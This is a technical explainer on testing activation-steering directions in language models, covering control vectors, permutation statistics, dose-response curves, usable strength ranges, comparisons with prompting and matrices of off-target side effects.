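A model's activations vary far more along some directions than others. A purely random vector mostly points along low-variance directions, so the steering direction might outperform it just by pointing along a high-variance one. The next control is therefore a random mixture of the main directions of variation, found with principal component analysis (PCA). Luo and colleagues used the top eight.

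Random vectors that vary in the same way as real activations are a harder control to beat than purely random vectors. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) compared the two in GPT-2 Small and found that, at equal length, the first kind changed the model's predictions more. Luo and colleagues found a difference even at equal KL. The top 5% of purely random vectors raised the anti-sycophancy score by at least 2.35, and the top 5% of subspace vectors raised it by at least 3.84. The real direction raised it by 4.23, more than any of the 320 vectors of each kind.

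This is partly because vectors drawn from an eight-dimensional subspace are much more likely to lie close to the steering direction than purely random ones. About 8% of the subspace vectors had a cosine of 0.5 or more with the steering direction, and none of the purely random vectors did.

### Scrambled labels

Neither kind of random vector tests the procedure that produced the steering direction. Averaging the differences between pairs of answers might give an effective vector even if the answers were labeled sycophantic or non-sycophantic at random. To check this, the researcher swaps the labels in each pair with 50% probability and averages the differences again. This removes the consistent link between the answers and their labels while keeping the examples, layer and method the same.

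| Controls (320 of each) | 95th percentile of effect | Number that beat 4.23 | Adjusted p-value | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction | Share with cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.0094 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Random, in the top-eight subspace | 3.84 | 0 | 0.0094 | 0.34 | 7.8% |
| Scrambled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 0.0156 | 0.58 | 25.3% |

Four scrambled directions had a larger effect than the real one, so the real direction failed this comparison at the 1% threshold Luo and colleagues had set. At the more usual 5% level, its average effect would have passed all three comparisons.

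The p-values come from counting. If k of B controls do at least as well as the real direction, then

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

The extra 1 counts the real direction, which would be one more random draw if its labels meant nothing. When no control does as well as the real direction, p is 1/(B + 1), its lowest possible value. Testing against three kinds of control also gives three opportunities for a false positive, so the researchers applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it. For the smallest p-value to reach 1% after correction, 3/(B + 1) must be at most 0.01, so B must be at least 299. An initial screen with 100 controls of each kind could not have reached 1% whatever the data, because its lowest possible adjusted p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03.

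The researchers required an adjusted p-value below 0.01. With 299 controls it would have been exactly 0.01, so they needed at least 300. They used 320, which gave 3/321, or about 0.0093. The scrambled controls had the largest p-value, 5/321, which the correction doesn't change. That comparison would have passed if only two scrambled directions had beaten the real one, but four did, so it failed.

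### Why scrambled directions resemble the real one

The four scrambled directions that outperformed the real one had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were close to being copies. This is surprising because the coin flips were supposed to remove the labels' effect on the direction.

For example, suppose that each of 100 pairs gives a difference vector of length 5, with 3 units along a direction that all the pairs share and 4 units along a direction of its own. Averaging keeps the 3 shared units, while the individual parts mostly cancel, leaving about 4/√100 = 0.4. The real steering direction is therefore almost entirely the shared one.

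When the researcher scrambles the labels by coin flip, a typical run might give 55 heads and 45 tails, which leaves 3 × (55 − 45)/100 = 0.3 units of the shared direction. The individual parts still come to about 0.4, because they cancel just as well with random signs. The result has length √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so its cosine with the shared direction is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The scrambled vector is about one-sixth as long as the real one, but the researcher then scales it up to the same dose, which restores its effect.

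Using more pairs doesn't change the typical cosine. With 10,000 pairs, an equally typical split of 5,050 to 4,950 leaves a shared part of 0.03 units and an individual part of 0.04, and the cosine is again 0.6. Both parts shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs, so their ratio stays the same.

In general, let dᵢ be the difference vector for pair i and u the real direction scaled to length 1. The standard deviation of the cosine is then approximately

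A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. A is high when each pair's difference lies mostly along the average difference, so very consistent examples produce scrambled controls that closely resemble the real direction. For the anti-sycophancy direction A was 0.61, and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. Luo and colleagues simulated the same calculation for 21 combinations of behaviour, model and layer, all from two related Qwen series. The standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and A predicted it well (r = 0.98).

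The p-value of 0.0156 is still valid, because the test holds as long as either order of each pair would be equally likely if the labels had no real connection to the activations. But a steering direction can fail the test because near-copies of it work slightly better, which is hardly evidence that its label is wrong. Passing is stronger evidence, because the direction has to outperform those near-copies. The researchers left their negative verdict in place and recommend publishing A and the cosines alongside any scrambled-label result. Computing them takes a few lines of linear algebra and no further runs of the model.

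The 960 controls also show that many noticeably different directions produce most of the steering direction's effect. Controls whose cosine with that direction was near 0.3 produced 73% of its effect on average, those near 0.5 produced 85%, and those near 0.9 produced 97%. These averages mix three kinds of control and come from an analysis that the researchers planned only after seeing the results, but they are a good reason not to say that anyone has found "the" anti-sycophancy direction.

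### The spread of the controls matters more than their mean

A scrambled direction is as likely to point away from the real direction as towards it, so the effects of scrambled controls can cancel when averaged. If half the controls had a cosine of 0.9 with the real direction and half had −0.9, their average effect would be close to zero, even though half of them would reproduce nearly all of the real effect.

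Raj tested 109 steering interventions across four models and seven behaviours, all already chosen to limit damage to other abilities. He compared each with 20 random vectors of equal length, 20 scrambled-label directions, and up to 20 random vectors matched on KL. The real directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the controls raised it by 0.001, 0.001 and 0.003 respectively. By this measure, the real directions appear to outperform all three kinds of control by about the same margin.

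The results differ considerably by type of control when we compare each real direction with the 97.5th percentile of its controls. The real direction exceeded that level for 96% of interventions with random vectors of equal length, 84% with KL-matched vectors, and 72% with scrambled labels. In Llama 3.1, the figure for scrambled labels was only 53%. We would also expect the drop from 96% to 84% if some of the equal-length vectors were too small a dose.

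These percentages are rough. With 20 controls, the 97.5th percentile is close to the best control, and no p-value can be lower than 1/21 (about 0.048), so Raj treats the comparison as descriptive. He matched KL to within 10% on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours, but 18% of attempts on the Mistral model failed to produce a match.

His near-zero average for random vectors also seems to conflict with Luo and colleagues, whose random vectors raised the score by 1.12, about a quarter of the real effect. This may be because he pooled interventions that increase a behaviour with interventions that decrease it. A disturbance that always raised the score would count as a success in the first group and a failure in the second, so it would largely cancel out in the average. Someone who steers in only one direction needs to know how large that upward shift is.

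The cancelling happens only when the researcher adds a direction. Removing v and removing −v are the same operation, so removing a scrambled direction has the same effect whether it points forwards or backwards. Eftekharizadeh reports a possible example. The experiment added a misleading cue to multiple-choice questions, in the form of a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer, and tested whether the model used the cue again when explaining its choice. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, removing the direction for the cue shifted the first word of the explanation slightly towards what a different cue would have produced.

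The shift was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue itself, but in all three runs it was larger than the shift from random vectors matched to the model's activations. However, directions computed from scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the shift with edits of similar size. They resembled the real direction, which could explain much of this. Scrambling also changed which answer options the method compared, so the control didn't perfectly isolate the effect of the labels. Even so, testing against random vectors alone would have made the effect look specific, as in the Qwen task-vector experiment described earlier.

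### Reversing the direction

Adding −v takes one extra run and needs almost no adjustment to be a fair comparison, because α is squared in the KL formula, so v and −v give the same KL for small interventions. If steering works by damaging the model, both signs should move the score the same way. The anti-sycophancy direction passed this test easily, as v changed the score by +4.23 and −v changed it by −3.90.

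Reversing a steering direction does not always reverse its effect. Raj had an AI judge rate free-form answers for hallucination on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering towards hallucination, but it was also about 2.08 with steering away from it. He chose the strength for each sign separately, so the two interventions were not exact opposites, but a direction that controlled hallucination should still have produced different scores. In the same test for sycophancy, the average fell from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with negative steering and rose to 2.77 with positive steering.

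A related control uses a direction for a competing concept. Wu and colleagues count a direction for Paris as specific only if it raises the probability of Paris relative to Tokyo, a separately built direction for Tokyo does the reverse, and random vectors do neither. They tested 24 concepts in five Qwen3 models, and 71% to 100% passed, depending on the model.

Reversing a direction can't reveal a flaw in the examples used to build it, because the flaw's effect reverses too. In one set that Luo and colleagues used to build directions, every positive answer began with "No" and every negative one with "Yes". A direction that only made the model say "No" would pass the reversal test. It could also outperform random vectors and directions built from scrambled labels, since scrambling breaks the labels' link with "No" as well as their link with honesty.

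The researchers' test can catch this kind of error. It uses 64 facts that the user had either right or wrong. Across two models and two scoring methods, steering always raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong. It also lowered that score when the user was right, in every combination except the Qwen pass described earlier. This looks more like an increase in contradicting the user than an increase in truthfulness.

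Qwen had the better result on the scores, but steering improved DeepSeek's written answers more, as judged by three human raters. It made DeepSeek state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, with no loss when the user was right. Qwen's gain was less than 2 points and could easily have been chance.

The effect also weakened on new material. On 1,024 items based on a fact-checking dataset, with directions rebuilt from the same source, steering still raised the Qwen model's score and reverse steering lowered it, but the model did not choose the correct answer reliably more often. In a Gemma model, steering with either sign lowered the score, which is the pattern the reversal test is meant to detect. None of the three models tested passed the full comparison with controls.

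### Showing that the test can be passed

A failed test is hard to interpret if nothing could have passed it. This matters for the anti-sycophancy direction because it also failed a second requirement. Luo and colleagues required it to beat the controls on the worst-affected items as well as on average. They measured this by the seventh-lowest change among the 128 items, roughly the fifth percentile, where steering lowered the score by 1.5. The direction was far from passing against any of the three kinds of control (adjusted p-values of 0.79 to 0.97).

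At least seven items therefore moved substantially the wrong way, even though the average rose by 4.23. But the comparison may be harsh on any effective direction, since a vector with large effects can do worse on individual items than a random vector with small effects. The researchers had not established how often a good direction would pass this part of the test, so they call the result a failure to establish specificity, not evidence against it.

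They later ran positive controls, which are directions that should pass the test. The main one makes a model continue English text in French. With 512 items and 999 controls of each kind, it passed the full test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, including the part on the worst-affected items. A direction for less toxic language, which they expected to be harder, passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

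The positive controls show that a direction can pass the test, but they were given a slightly different version of it. Their scrambled directions were balanced, with exactly eight of every 16 pairs swapped. In the earlier example with 100 pairs, swapping exactly 50 would leave none of the shared direction. Balanced scrambled directions should therefore resemble the real direction less and be easier to beat, so the anti-sycophancy direction might have done better against them. None of the three passes held up under a check that let the odds for each pair's order move from even to 1.1 to 1.

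A second kind of positive control measures sensitivity directly. The researchers calculated the gradient of the anti-sycophancy score, the direction that raises the score fastest, and built artificial directions with known cosines to it. At the same KL, directions with a cosine of 0.02 raised the score by 1.70, and those with a cosine of 0.20 raised it by 4.27. Only the directions with a cosine of 0.20 reliably exceeded the 95th percentile of all three kinds of control. Those with a cosine of 0.15 did not, and the real steering direction's cosine with the gradient was 0.154.

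A direction built to affect the score about as well as the real one could also fail. This is largely due to the scrambled-label controls, since a cosine of 0.07 was enough to beat all 320 purely random vectors. A researcher who reports that a direction failed against scrambled labels should also report the smallest built-in effect that comparison can detect.

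## Dose-response curves for steering strength

Dose-response curves plot the effects of steering against its strength. Researchers need them to find out how much of a direction to add, and whether any amount changes the target behaviour without damaging something else. A control experiment at one strength can't answer either question, though it can show that an effect is specific to a particular direction.

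Mechanistic Validity, a website that applies the standards of older sciences to claims about how models work, recommends testing at least five strengths and plotting the target on the same axes as an off-target measure. Four quantities describe the result:

- The threshold is the lowest strength that reliably changes the target behaviour.
- The half-maximal dose, α50, is the strength that produces half of the largest effect.
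- The plateau is that largest effect, Emax, which extra strength does not increase.
- The off-target onset is the lowest strength at which another behaviour starts to get worse.

The usable range of steering strengths lies between the strength at which the target behaviour starts to respond and the strength at which other behaviours start to get worse. Pharmacologists call the equivalent range of doses the therapeutic window. If other behaviours get worse before the target responds, there is no usable range.

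### The Hill equation

Pharmacologists often describe a dose-response curve with an equation that Hill published in 1910, in work on haemoglobin:

E = Emax·αⁿ / (αⁿ + α50ⁿ)

E is the effect at strength α. When α equals α50, the two terms in the denominator are equal, so E is half of Emax for any value of n. The exponent n sets the steepness of the curve. Going from 10% to 90% of the maximum effect takes an 81-fold increase in α if n = 1, but only a 9-fold increase if n = 2.

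Mechanistic Validity gives an example with made-up numbers. A researcher steers a model towards correct subject-verb agreement ("the keys are", not "the keys is") and measures its accuracy on that task. To check for off-target effects, the researcher also measures perplexity on ordinary text, which is higher when the model predicts text less well. A perplexity of 18.4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 18.4 equally likely tokens.

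| Strength α | Accuracy | Gain (points) | Gain from Hill equation | Perplexity | Rise | Gain ÷ rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.1% | – | – | 18.4 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 63.0% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 18.5 | 0.1 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 65.4% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 18.7 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 69.2% | 7.1 | 7.1 | 19.1 | 0.7 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 71.8% | 9.7 | 9.4 | 21.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 71.9% | 9.8 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 68.1% | 6.0 | 9.8 | 41.2 | 22.8 | 0.3 |

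The Hill column uses Emax = 9.8, α50 = 1.33 and n = 2.4, and it stays within 0.3 points of the data up to strength 10. The threshold is about 1, and accuracy is close to its plateau by 5. Mechanistic Validity also puts the off-target onset at about 5, so the usable range is 1 to 5. A researcher who tested only strength 20 would report that accuracy rose by 6 points and perplexity more than doubled. Strength 2 gives a larger gain and raises perplexity by only 0.7.

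The Hill equation fails at strength 20 because its curve never falls, while measured curves sometimes do. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models on a summarization task. When they steered towards a particular topic, the topic score rose as strength increased to 2, but dropped at strength 5 because the text had degraded.

Fitting a curve through such a collapse can give a badly wrong half-maximal dose. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found an example in an OLMo model working as a tool-using agent. The response reached 0.995 at strength 30 and fell to about zero at strength 43, where only 1% of outputs were coherent. The fitted curve sloped downwards with a midpoint of 37.1, although the response had passed the halfway mark before strength 30. Pinto excluded this result, an artefact of the fit that had been the largest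 shift of its kind in the study.

Other responses don't level off at the strengths tested. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards five moral concerns, and a straight line explained at least 90% of the variation in each response. The slope for authority was less than a fifth of the slope for care. A slope is a fair summary of such data, but a straight line has no plateau and therefore no half-maximal dose, so finding either would require stronger doses.

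### Damage has no natural starting point

The off-target onset sounds like a property of the model, but it depends on how much damage the researcher counts. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved this for a simplified language model that has learned its training text perfectly. As strength increases from zero, the average prediction loss (the logarithm of perplexity) rises with the square of the strength:

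increase in loss ≈ ½α² × variance

For a perfectly trained model, the increase in loss equals the KL divergence, so the variance is that of the changes in the logits, the same as in the KL formula.

Damage grows with the square of the steering strength because training has already brought the average loss to a minimum. A small push in any direction therefore raises the loss, and a push twice as large raises it about four times as much. Since there is no strength below which the damage is exactly zero, a researcher has to choose how much damage to tolerate before counting it as the onset. Quadrupling that tolerance doubles the strength at which the onset occurs.

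Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven real models, with target concepts such as joy, evil and sycophancy. The target concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. The loss, measured on a million tokens of web text, rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off. The loss levels off because a transformer rescales its activations before using them. Once αv is much larger than the original activation, the output depends almost entirely on v rather than on the prompt, so more steering barely raises the loss.

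The square law applies to the average loss because training minimises it. Training doesn't minimise a model's refusal rate or sycophancy score, so these can rise or fall roughly in proportion to the dose, as the untargeted feature did in the two-feature example. A weak dose therefore protects fluency better than it protects other safety behaviours. Halving a small dose cuts the damage to general text prediction to about a quarter, but it may only halve the change in a closely related behaviour.

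Some side effects nevertheless appear to start suddenly. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 models began to produce Chinese words at strengths of 0.03 and above, six times its recommended safe starting point. The words matched the intended emotion, but a safety filter that checks only text in the prompt's language might miss them. The probability of those words may have started rising at strengths well below 0.03. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that a token's probability can change considerably while remaining too low for the token to appear in sampled text. Measuring token probabilities can therefore reveal a side effect at lower strengths than reading the model's answers can.

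The steering strength at the onset of damage also depends on the kind of damage. Braun and colleagues found that at high strengths, the models' summaries included invented facts that suited the steering, such as happy events that were not in the article. At even higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the target. Testing only for repetition would have overestimated where damage begins. Larger models generally tolerated stronger steering.

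Steering Llama 8B for sentiment left summary quality steady at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. Steering it for toxicity lowered quality substantially above strength 1, but produced toxic language only at strength 2 or more. Toxicity steering therefore had no usable range in that model, probably because safety training had made toxic language harder to induce.

Before these studies, Anthropic's *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), which was mainly about social bias, had reported a "sweet spot" between −5 and 5 where steering with sparse autoencoder features did not significantly affect the capabilities it tested. That range applies only to the scale used in that experiment, and finding no significant effect is weaker evidence than passing an equivalence test.

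### The trouble with dividing benefit by damage

Mechanistic Validity summarises specificity with a selectivity index, the effect on the target divided by the effect on something else. In the example, the index is in the last column of the table and falls from about 10 at strength 2 to 3.3 at strength 5 and 1.2 at strength 10. These values can be compared with each other because they all use the same units. Raising the strength from 5 to 10 increases accuracy by only 0.1 points and perplexity by 5.4 points, which is a bad trade.

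The index is much less useful on its own. Mechanistic Validity compares it with cut-offs it describes as conventions from drug development, where a value below 10 is not selective, one above 100 is acceptable and one above 1,000 is excellent. It judges the value of 10 at strength 2 to be at the borderline.

But this index of 10 is in percentage points of accuracy per point of perplexity, so it changes with the units. If we write accuracy as a fraction, the gain is 0.071 and the index is 0.1. If we keep percentage points but measure the damage as the increase in average loss, which is 0.037, the index is about 190. The same intervention would be unselective by one calculation and acceptable by another. Pharmacologists usually avoid this problem by dividing one dose by another, such as the dose that causes harm by the dose that works, so the units cancel. In the example, the equivalent ratio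 is the off-target onset divided by the threshold, or 5/1 = 5.

The index also tends to be higher at doses too weak to be useful. If the benefit grows in proportion to a small dose and the damage grows with the square of the dose, halving the dose doubles the index. At very low doses, the index depends heavily on measurement error. At strength 0.5, a perplexity rise of 0.05 would give an index of 18 and a rise of 0.15 would give 6, though both rises are within rounding error of the 0.1 in the table.

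Finally, the index depends on which off-target measure the researcher chooses. Mechanistic Validity considers this choice more important than the cut-off, and recommends including at least one task related to the target. Even a nonspecific intervention can score well if the off-target measure is unrelated to the target.

### Stating tolerances

Researchers can compare gain and damage measured in different units by dividing each by a threshold. Let b be the gain divided by the smallest gain worth having, and let d be the damage divided by the largest damage the researcher will accept. A steering strength is usable if b is at least 1 and d is at most 1.

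Suppose the smallest worthwhile gain is 5 points of accuracy and perplexity may rise by at most 5%, or 0.92. At strength 1, b = 3.3/5 = 0.66, so the steering is too weak. At strength 2, b = 7.1/5 = 1.42 and d = 0.7/0.92 = 0.76, so the strength is usable. At strength 5, d = 2.9/0.92 = 3.2, so the damage is too great. Measuring damage by loss instead of perplexity would not change these verdicts, because a 5% rise in perplexity always corresponds to the same increase in loss.

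The usable range still depends on the tolerance. Strength 5 also becomes usable if perplexity may rise by 20%, but none of the tested strengths is usable if it may rise by only 1%. The choice of tolerance depends on what matters in a particular application, and the index does not show that choice.

Dividing b by d would be a mistake, because the ratio can be high even when b is too low. If b is 0.2 and d is 0.1, the ratio is 2, but the steering achieves only a fifth of the smallest gain worth having. When there are several off-target behaviours, each needs its own tolerance, and a strength is usable only if it stays within all of them.

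### Whether a usable range survives new data

Raj applied this approach to real models. His budgets allowed a model to lose at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points of accuracy on each of three multiple-choice tests: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation).

For each of four models and seven behaviours, Raj chose the layer where steering had the most effect, then tried nine strengths from −2 to 2. From the strengths that met the budget, he picked the one with the largest gain in the intended direction, and he used zero if none qualified. To meet the budget, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy had to be within it on all three tests, which makes this a one-sided equivalence test. He calls the best achievable gain at each budget the behaviour-capability frontier. These choices produced the 109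 interventions that he later compared with control directions.

He then fixed the settings and tested them on new questions. A setting passed if it still had a reliable effect on the target and met the budget.

| Budget (points) | Cases where the procedure chose to steer | Target effect held up | Capabilities stayed within budget | Both | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 of 56 | 23 | 9 | 9 | 37.5% |
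| 3 | 55 of 56 | 48 | 44 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 | 56 of 56 | not stated | not stated | 43 | 76.8% |

The survival percentages have different denominators. Out of all 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, the procedure produced a setting that survived in 16% at the 1-point budget, 71% at 3 points and 77% at 5 points. Loss of capabilities was the main obstacle at the 1-point budget. The average gain in the target behaviour fell only from 0.125 to 0.124 on new data.

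Low survival at the 1-point limit may reflect sampling noise, as Raj warns, so it doesn't show that steering usually lowers accuracy by more than a point. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 4% of 1,500 questions, half for better and half for worse. The 95% interval then extends about 1 point on either side of the observed change. An intervention that doesn't change accuracy on average would fail a 1-point limit about half the time on each test, and it has to pass three. Enforcing such a strict limit requires much larger tests.

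Settings that pass these tests can also degrade performance that the tests don't measure. Raj evaluated the settings chosen at the 3-point budget on two measures not used to choose them. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63% on average, and generally rose more when the added vector was larger relative to the activations. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, fell by 10.24 points on average.

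Raj tested GSM8K with only 64 questions, so a single answer is worth about 1.6 points. The confidence interval supported a drop in only 14 of the 56 conditions and included zero in the other 42. Every condition used the same 64 questions, so averaging over conditions does not remove the chance error from choosing them. Some loss of mathematical ability seems likely, but its size is uncertain. One possible reason for a larger loss on GSM8K is that the model has to write out a solution while it is being steered, so errors can build up, whereas a multiple-choice test needs only one decision.

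### Comparing steering with prompting

A usable range of strengths shows that steering can work with acceptable side effects, but simply asking the model to behave differently might work better. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, included that comparison in SteerScope, an evaluation suite with 15 metrics. They tested 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, including many forms of activation steering, two kinds of prompting, and two kinds of fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights.

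Yang and colleagues tried to make a model's answers express a given concept, using up to 500 concepts. A language model scored how clearly each answer expressed its concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven other metrics measured side effects on fluency, relevance to the question, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness, resistance to jailbreaks and other abilities. The researchers divided each change by the metric's full range and averaged the eleven results. A combined score of 0.10 means the metrics got worse by 10% of their range on average.

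No activation steering method had a stronger effect than the main prompting method without a larger combined side effect. In that prompting method, another language model writes a short instruction for each concept, and the researchers put it before the user's question. A-PSR, the best-known exception on narrower benchmarks, learns a direction for every layer and adjusts its strength token by token. In a test on 50 concepts with the larger model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.41 and prompting raised it by 1.08. But A-PSR lowered the relevance score by 0.20 and the fluency score by 0.10, while prompting lowered each by about 0.04. All three scores run from 0 to 2. Someone who needs the stronger effect may still prefer A-PSR.

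The task may favour prompting. A model that works an unrelated concept into every answer will often stray from the question, so the relevance score partly reflects how well the model expresses the target concept. The result may not hold for behaviours that prompting doesn't reliably change. Braun and colleagues found that steering controlled small models' summaries more strongly than prompting did, while the two were about equal in larger models. Prompting did almost no harm to quality. Combining the two gave the best trade-off between control and quality, because a suitable prompt reduced the steering strength needed. Gemma 12B needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift sentiment substantially by steering alone, but only 0.5 with a prompt.

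The SteerScope comparison also depends on how we weight the side effects. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and counted how often no other method beat prompting on both efficacy and combined side effects. This held in 99.8% to 100% of draws when the weights were roughly equal or when every set of weights was equally likely. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, this fell to 89% of draws for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects might find a method that beats prompting.

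Averaging can also hide the most important side effect. If steering made jailbreaks succeed 22 percentage points more often and changed nothing else, the combined score would rise by only 0.02, and an improvement in mathematics could cancel that rise. For a safety intervention, setting a separate tolerance for each metric is safer than combining the metrics with any set of weights.

On the smaller model, several methods raised MMLU accuracy at low strengths, and reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Yang and colleagues conclude that the gain came from an overlap between the concept and the tested ability, not from weak disturbance in general. Such a gain is compatible with the square law, since training minimises the average loss on text, not the error rate on MMLU. A test that checks only for damage will miss off-target improvements.

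### The same strength in a new setting

A usable range measured in one setting may not apply in another, so a dose chosen in chat could be too strong for one agent and too weak for another. Pinto compared the half-maximal dose, which produces half the maximum effect, in single-turn chat and in an agent setting, where the model follows a fixed format, calls tools and reads the results over several turns. The agent dose was 62% of the chat dose for Gemma 3 12B, and 36% for Qwen2.5 7B when the aim was to stop it refusing. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was about 21% higher than in chat, although that difference was no longer statistically clear under a stricter rule for excluding high doses.

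Researchers often compare steering across settings by dividing the effect in the agent setting by the effect in chat, but this ratio depends on steering strength, so testing a single strength can mislead. For Llama, the ratio was 0.07 at one strength and 1.11 at another, because chat began to respond at lower strengths than the agent did, and both were near their plateau at high strengths. For Qwen2.5 7B, the agent responded first, and the ratio fell from 10 to 0.8 in one experiment. In all five cases where Pinto could check, the agent setting seemed to strengthen steering at some doses and weaken it at others. Comparing half-maximal doses, the strengths that produce half the maximum effect, avoids this ambiguity if the researcher measures enough of each curve.

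Changing the prompt language can increase the damage from steering while leaving the benefit almost unchanged. Yang and colleagues chose one strength for each method using English prompts, then tested it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, steering reduced relevance more in these languages than in English for 11 of the 13 methods, and fluency more for 9. With a direction made by subtracting average activations, the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. The concept score rose by 0.31 in both cases, so a developer who checked only the target behaviour in the other languages would have missed the extra damage.

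## Measuring and predicting effects on other behaviours

Most steering experiments check a few off-target behaviours that the researcher chose by hand, so we can't tell from them how common side effects are. Ong and colleagues instead listed 67 behaviours, built a steering direction for each, and scored how steering with each direction changed all 67. They call the result a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each behaviour they steered and a column for each behaviour they scored. They then tried to predict its entries without steering the model.

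They did this for three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours come from general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. They include showing empathy, writing unit tests and refusing borderline requests.

### Building the matrix

The researchers built each steering direction from about 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They used a direction only if it reliably moved the score of its target behaviour the right way, which left 52 in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. They still scored the behaviours they couldn't steer, because steering another behaviour might change those too.

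They calibrated the strength separately for each direction. The usable window was the widest range of α, positive and negative, in which the text did not become too repetitive and its perplexity under the unsteered model rose by at most 20%. These limits protect only fluency, so a strength inside the window can still do a lot of damage to other behaviours.

A side effect can appear only on prompts where the affected behaviour could occur. For example, a model has little reason to show empathy when asked to fix a broken function. Ong and colleagues therefore used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight", coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset customers, creative writing tasks, and borderline harmful requests.

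For each of these 96 prompts, the researchers tried five evenly spaced strengths and sampled four answers at each. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on every behaviour, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. They fitted a straight line to the 20 scores for each prompt, averaged the 96 slopes, and multiplied the result by the width of the window. Suppose strengths of −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02 give average empathy scores of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The slope is 10 points per unit of strength and the window is 0.04 wide, so the effect is 0.4 points. The full matrix required about 128,000 answers per model.

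A straight line fit most responses reasonably well, so side effects grow roughly in proportion to the dose within these windows. A test for curvature rejected the straight line for 12% to 23% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but fitting a curve explained only a little more of the variation.

Ong and colleagues counted an effect as real only if it was consistent enough across prompts. The matrix for Gemma-3-4B has 3,432 off-target entries, so about 170 would pass a 5% test by chance. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false positives among the reported effects below 5%. They also split the prompts into two halves and built a matrix from each. The rank correlation between the two matrices was 0.73, 0.84 and 0.86 in the three models, and the 100 largest effects in each half almost always had the same sign in the other.

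### Common side effects with a shared pattern

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median size was 0.20 points in the smaller Gemma model and 0.25 in the other two. These sizes are differences between the two ends of the window, so steering from zero to one end would typically cause about half as much change. The largest tenth of the effects exceeded 0.44 points in the smaller Gemma model and about 0.77 in the others.

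Some of the largest effects would be hard to guess. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative (unrequested suggestions and next steps) by 1.09 points, and steering towards more secure code raised it by 0.92. The number of side effects also varied widely. The direction for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, compared with 9 for the direction for detecting harmful intent.

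Steering with random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This control covered six entries of the matrix with one random seed, and purely random vectors are the easiest controls to beat, so the result rules out little more than the possibility that an arbitrary vector would have had the same effects.

A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in each matrix. It is a scale that runs from terse responses to elaborate ones, in which the model shows more initiative, gives more examples and builds up its explanations step by step. Many directions push the model toward one end of this scale, whatever their other effects.

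Ong and colleagues checked in two ways whether the judge just gives long answers higher scores on everything. In unsteered answers, the strongest pattern among the 67 scores explained only 9% to 10% of the variance, so the judge doesn't normally merge these behaviours. They also adjusted the scores for answer length, and the pattern remained.

Correcting for elaboration would leave most side effects in place. About half of the significant effects came mainly from something else, and at least 80% kept their sign when the researchers removed the elaboration pattern. The pattern accounted for a larger share of the effects on four core safety behaviours in Qwen (60%, by squared size) than in the Gemma models (41% and 43%), so making Qwen more talkative may be a larger safety concern than doing the same to Gemma.

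### Why similarity is a poor guide

Comparing directions would take much less compute than steering with them. A researcher could compute the cosine between a new steering direction and the direction for each behaviour that should stay the same, and worry only about the behaviours with a high cosine.

Steering one behaviour often affects a second behaviour differently from how steering the second affects the first. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs (39, 95 and 53 pairs in the three models). Noise is an unlikely explanation, because across 200 random splits of the prompts, on average at least 95% of these pairs showed the same opposite signs in both halves.

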